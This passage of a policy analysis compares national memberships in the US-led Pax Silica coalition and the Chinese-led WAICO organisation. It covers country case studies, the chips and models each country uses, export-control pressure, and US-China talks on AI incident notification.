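The AI Opportunity Statement isn't in the table because its published text doesn't list its signatories. Japan's Foreign Ministry counts 35 "countries and regions" in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). One of them is Bahrain, whose ambassador signed although Pax Silica hadn't admitted the country, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). (The same article says Pax Silica has 35 members, which confuses the coalition's members with the statement's signatories.) Bahrain later backed the Paris Call too.

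Older groupings are split between the blocs. Of the OECD partnership's six members from outside the OECD, three joined WAICO and three (India, Singapore and Argentina) joined Pax Silica. Seven BRICS countries are in WAICO, but India and the United Arab Emirates are in Pax Silica. Serbia and Georgia belong to WAICO but are candidates to join the EU, which belongs to Pax Silica.

Most governments have joined neither body. If Kazakhstan is the only country in both, the two have 61 member countries in total, and 132 of the UN's 193 members are in neither. About 110 are in neither even if the EU's signature counts for all its member states. These include Nigeria, Mexico and Canada, though Canada attended Pax Silica's founding summit as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. Bean reports that critics consider the absence of Canada and Mexico a sign of inconsistency.

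### What the texts allow

The founding declaration of Pax Silica, which Australia's government published in full as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), does not mention membership of other organisations. The State Department said at the launch that the coalition was "not about isolating others", LatestLY reported. The AI Opportunity Statement has no exclusivity clause. China welcomes all parties to WAICO, according to Fudan University, and Magliveras, who goes through the WAICO agreement article by article, mentions no bar on joining a rival body.

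The two sides' texts on open models are also compatible. Signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement intend to advance "trusted AI models—including both open and closed-source models", according to the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO's members have agreed to encourage an open-source ecosystem. A government that signed both could follow both texts by helping local developers adapt and publish open-weight models.

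Pax Silica promises access only to "trusted partners", a term it doesn't define. The United States could therefore decide that a government with close ties to Chinese suppliers no longer qualifies, without amending any text.

### India

India wasn't at Pax Silica's founding summit in December 2025. The US ambassador said the next month that India would be invited, and it signed in February, on the last day of the Delhi AI summit (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*).

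India most needed computing power, which Bhandari calls the main constraint on its developers. Pax Silica offered access to chips without the licences that the diffusion rule would have required. The Indian government's Economic Survey described the coalition's purpose as spreading economic value across the whole AI supply chain, which would suit a country that wants to manufacture as well as buy.

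India also got a place among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but it got no protection from sudden changes in American policy. When India signed the Pax Silica declaration, Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency", Lokmat Times reported. In March, Bhandari advised Washington to assure partners that it wouldn't arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. The order to Anthropic three months later made no exception for Pax Silica members. The National reported that Helberg defended the government's "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models as a way to keep partners from being attacked.

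Bhandari expects India to hedge against depending too heavily on the United States. If India excludes Chinese suppliers from AI, it will probably do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Indian companies may still prefer cheap Chinese hardware. India also uses Chinese open models. In January 2025 its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers so that Indian data would stay in the country.

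### Indonesia

Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the WAICO agreement for his country, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He had also led Indonesia's tariff negotiations with Washington.

An unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in South-East Asia through AI capacity-building, and that it presented itself as a voice for developing countries being left behind (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). These remarks fit Indonesia well, since it has a large population and little computing power. But WAICO hasn't started normal work, so Indonesia has received little from its membership except a vote on the future Council and a chance at Chinese training places.

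Joining WAICO didn't rule Indonesia out of cooperation with the United States, since the State Department's August plans for Pax Pass still included it. Indonesia's inclusion on BIS's November chip list doesn't look like punishment for joining, because the list also includes Singapore and Thailand, and Thailand isn't known to belong to either body.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning it seeks good relations with Russia, China and the West at the same time. Its AI policy takes the same approach. Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister and the country's AI minister, signed the WAICO agreement. President Tokayev offered to host WAICO's first meeting only weeks after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica.

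Kazakhstan has something to offer each side. It is the world's largest producer of uranium and has other minerals that Pax Silica's members want to buy from outside China. It borders both China and Russia, and its support makes WAICO look less like a Chinese project. In return it wants computing power, and in November 2025 it announced a preliminary deal for up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips.

Belonging to both blocs has had no visible downside so far, but its benefits are also hard to see. Kazakhstan is among the countries that have needed a US licence for advanced chips since 2023, and joining Pax Silica doesn't seem to have changed that. It was also not one of the ten countries at the San Francisco signing.

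### The European Union

The European Commission said it signed the Pax Silica declaration to strengthen supply chains, create opportunities for European business and contribute to "the EU's tech sovereignty". Although Washington leads the coalition, the Commission argues that a more reliable supply of chips and materials would leave Europe less exposed to any single country. CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains* describes a package of measures to build up Europe's own capacity in chips, AI, cloud services and open-source technology, which the Commission adopted shortly before signing.

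So far the EU has gained closer cooperation and a voice in the coalition, but no guaranteed supplies. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe, despite being home to ASML, bargains weakly because it lacks a coherent semiconductor policy. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica in its own right, so the United States can negotiate with the Dutch government as well as with the EU.

The EU's signature hasn't closed its market to Chinese models, which face the same rules under the AI Act as American ones.

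### Which chips and models they use

| | Main chips | Examples of models |
|---|---|---|
| India | Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's AI chips | Indian-built models; DeepSeek on local servers |
| Indonesia | Nvidia | Sahabat-AI, which Indonesian companies built on open models from Meta and Google |
| Kazakhstan | Nvidia H200s in the national supercomputer | KazLLM, built on Meta's Llama; ChatGPT for teachers |
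| European Union | Nvidia, including about 24,000 chips in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer | Mistral's models; American hosted models |

All four rely mainly on American chips, including the two that joined China's organisation. Their choice of models doesn't follow their memberships either. Indonesia and Kazakhstan built national language models on American open weights, while India, which is in the American coalition, planned to host a Chinese model. Developers could combine technology from different countries because they had the weights and didn't need permission from the original company or its government. They can't do the same with chips because Chinese manufacturers still struggle to meet demand at home.

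### Pressure over equipment

Neither government appears to have publicly threatened a country for joining the other's group. The clearest American pressure has been about equipment.

In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Days later, Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced a project to install 3,000 of them and run DeepSeek's models on them. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, responded that "the full Chinese stack" had arrived. The minister's office withdrew the announcement within about a day, and the government said the project was private. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, to stop companies from passing them on to China.

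A further condition in Malaysia's October 2025 trade agreement with the United States required it to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Nine months later, Malaysia was among the first signatories of WAICO, which isn't a trade agreement.

The United Arab Emirates went further to reassure Washington. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese hardware and sold its investments in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are and who is using them, in place of occasional audits. The Emirati government then offered a similar system to all Pax Silica members at the June summit, Middle East AI News reported. If other members adopt it, the United States could more easily see whether a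 partner's data centre also serves Chinese customers.

For the Philippines, membership also has military implications. The hub planned at New Clark City could bring 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years, according to figures presented to the Philippine Senate in August. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* argues that the United States and its allies would have to protect the shipping routes to the hub, drawing them deeper into Manila's territorial dispute with Beijing. The article treats this as an opportunity for Manila to win stronger defence commitments. Some Filipinos disagree, and protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila the day before the Senate hearing.

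China has relied more on criticism than on setting conditions, and Pax Silica members can download Chinese open-weight models on the same terms as anyone else.

### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

The two leading powers are also negotiating directly. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give anything up, and the understanding included no way to check compliance, but it was the first time the two leaders had agreed to limit the use of AI.

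US-China talks on AI became more practical under Donald Trump. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, they discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Experts interviewed for the article thought the countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite their rivalry and American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology.

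Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. It ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the governments set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The two sides' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". The next exchange was due by November.

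Neither quoted announcement defines an incident or sets a time limit for reporting one. If a Chinese laboratory found that people were using an open-weight model to break into hospital networks, a quick warning would help American hospitals repair their systems, but the laboratory might fear that Washington would use it to justify new restrictions on Chinese models. The leaders also disagree about the danger of AI. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

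These contacts make it harder to justify asking smaller countries to break with one side. Indonesia's government, for example, can reasonably ask why it should avoid a Chinese-led organisation when the United States has its own AI dialogue with China.

### Hardening or hedging?

The membership lists give some support to the view that the blocs are hardening. Only one country is known to be in both blocs, no G7 country is in WAICO, and no WAICO member has backed the Paris Call. The San Francisco Declaration created an inner group within Pax Silica, whose members plan to work together against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). A US Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers both Pax Silica and foreign AI technologies, according to Bureaucracy Times.

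But the small overlap in membership doesn't prove that governments felt forced to choose. Pax Silica has mostly recruited countries with money, minerals or a chip industry, while WAICO mainly attracts countries that want help with AI, and few countries fit both descriptions. Both bodies are also very new, and signing either text committed a government to little, so membership is weak evidence of loyalty.

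Governments have hedged more than they have chosen between the blocs. India has stayed in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Indonesia signed up with China while its companies built on American models and chips. Bahrain backed an American statement and a French one without joining either bloc. Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the Delhi declaration. More than a hundred countries have joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica.

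The view that the blocs are hardening fits data centres much better than diplomacy. A government can sign texts in both Washington and Shanghai, but the November rule makes it hard for a data centre to buy American chips and rent many of them to Chinese companies. G42 had to give up Chinese hardware to become a trusted partner, although the UAE remains in BRICS. Other countries that want large numbers of American chips will probably face similar demands, regardless of which texts they have signed.

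Double membership would become harder if either body began to reserve real benefits for its members. For example, Pax Silica's inner group could get faster chip licences in return for excluding Chinese equipment, or WAICO's members could agree to write Chinese standards into their public contracts. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both, would then have to decide which membership was worth more.
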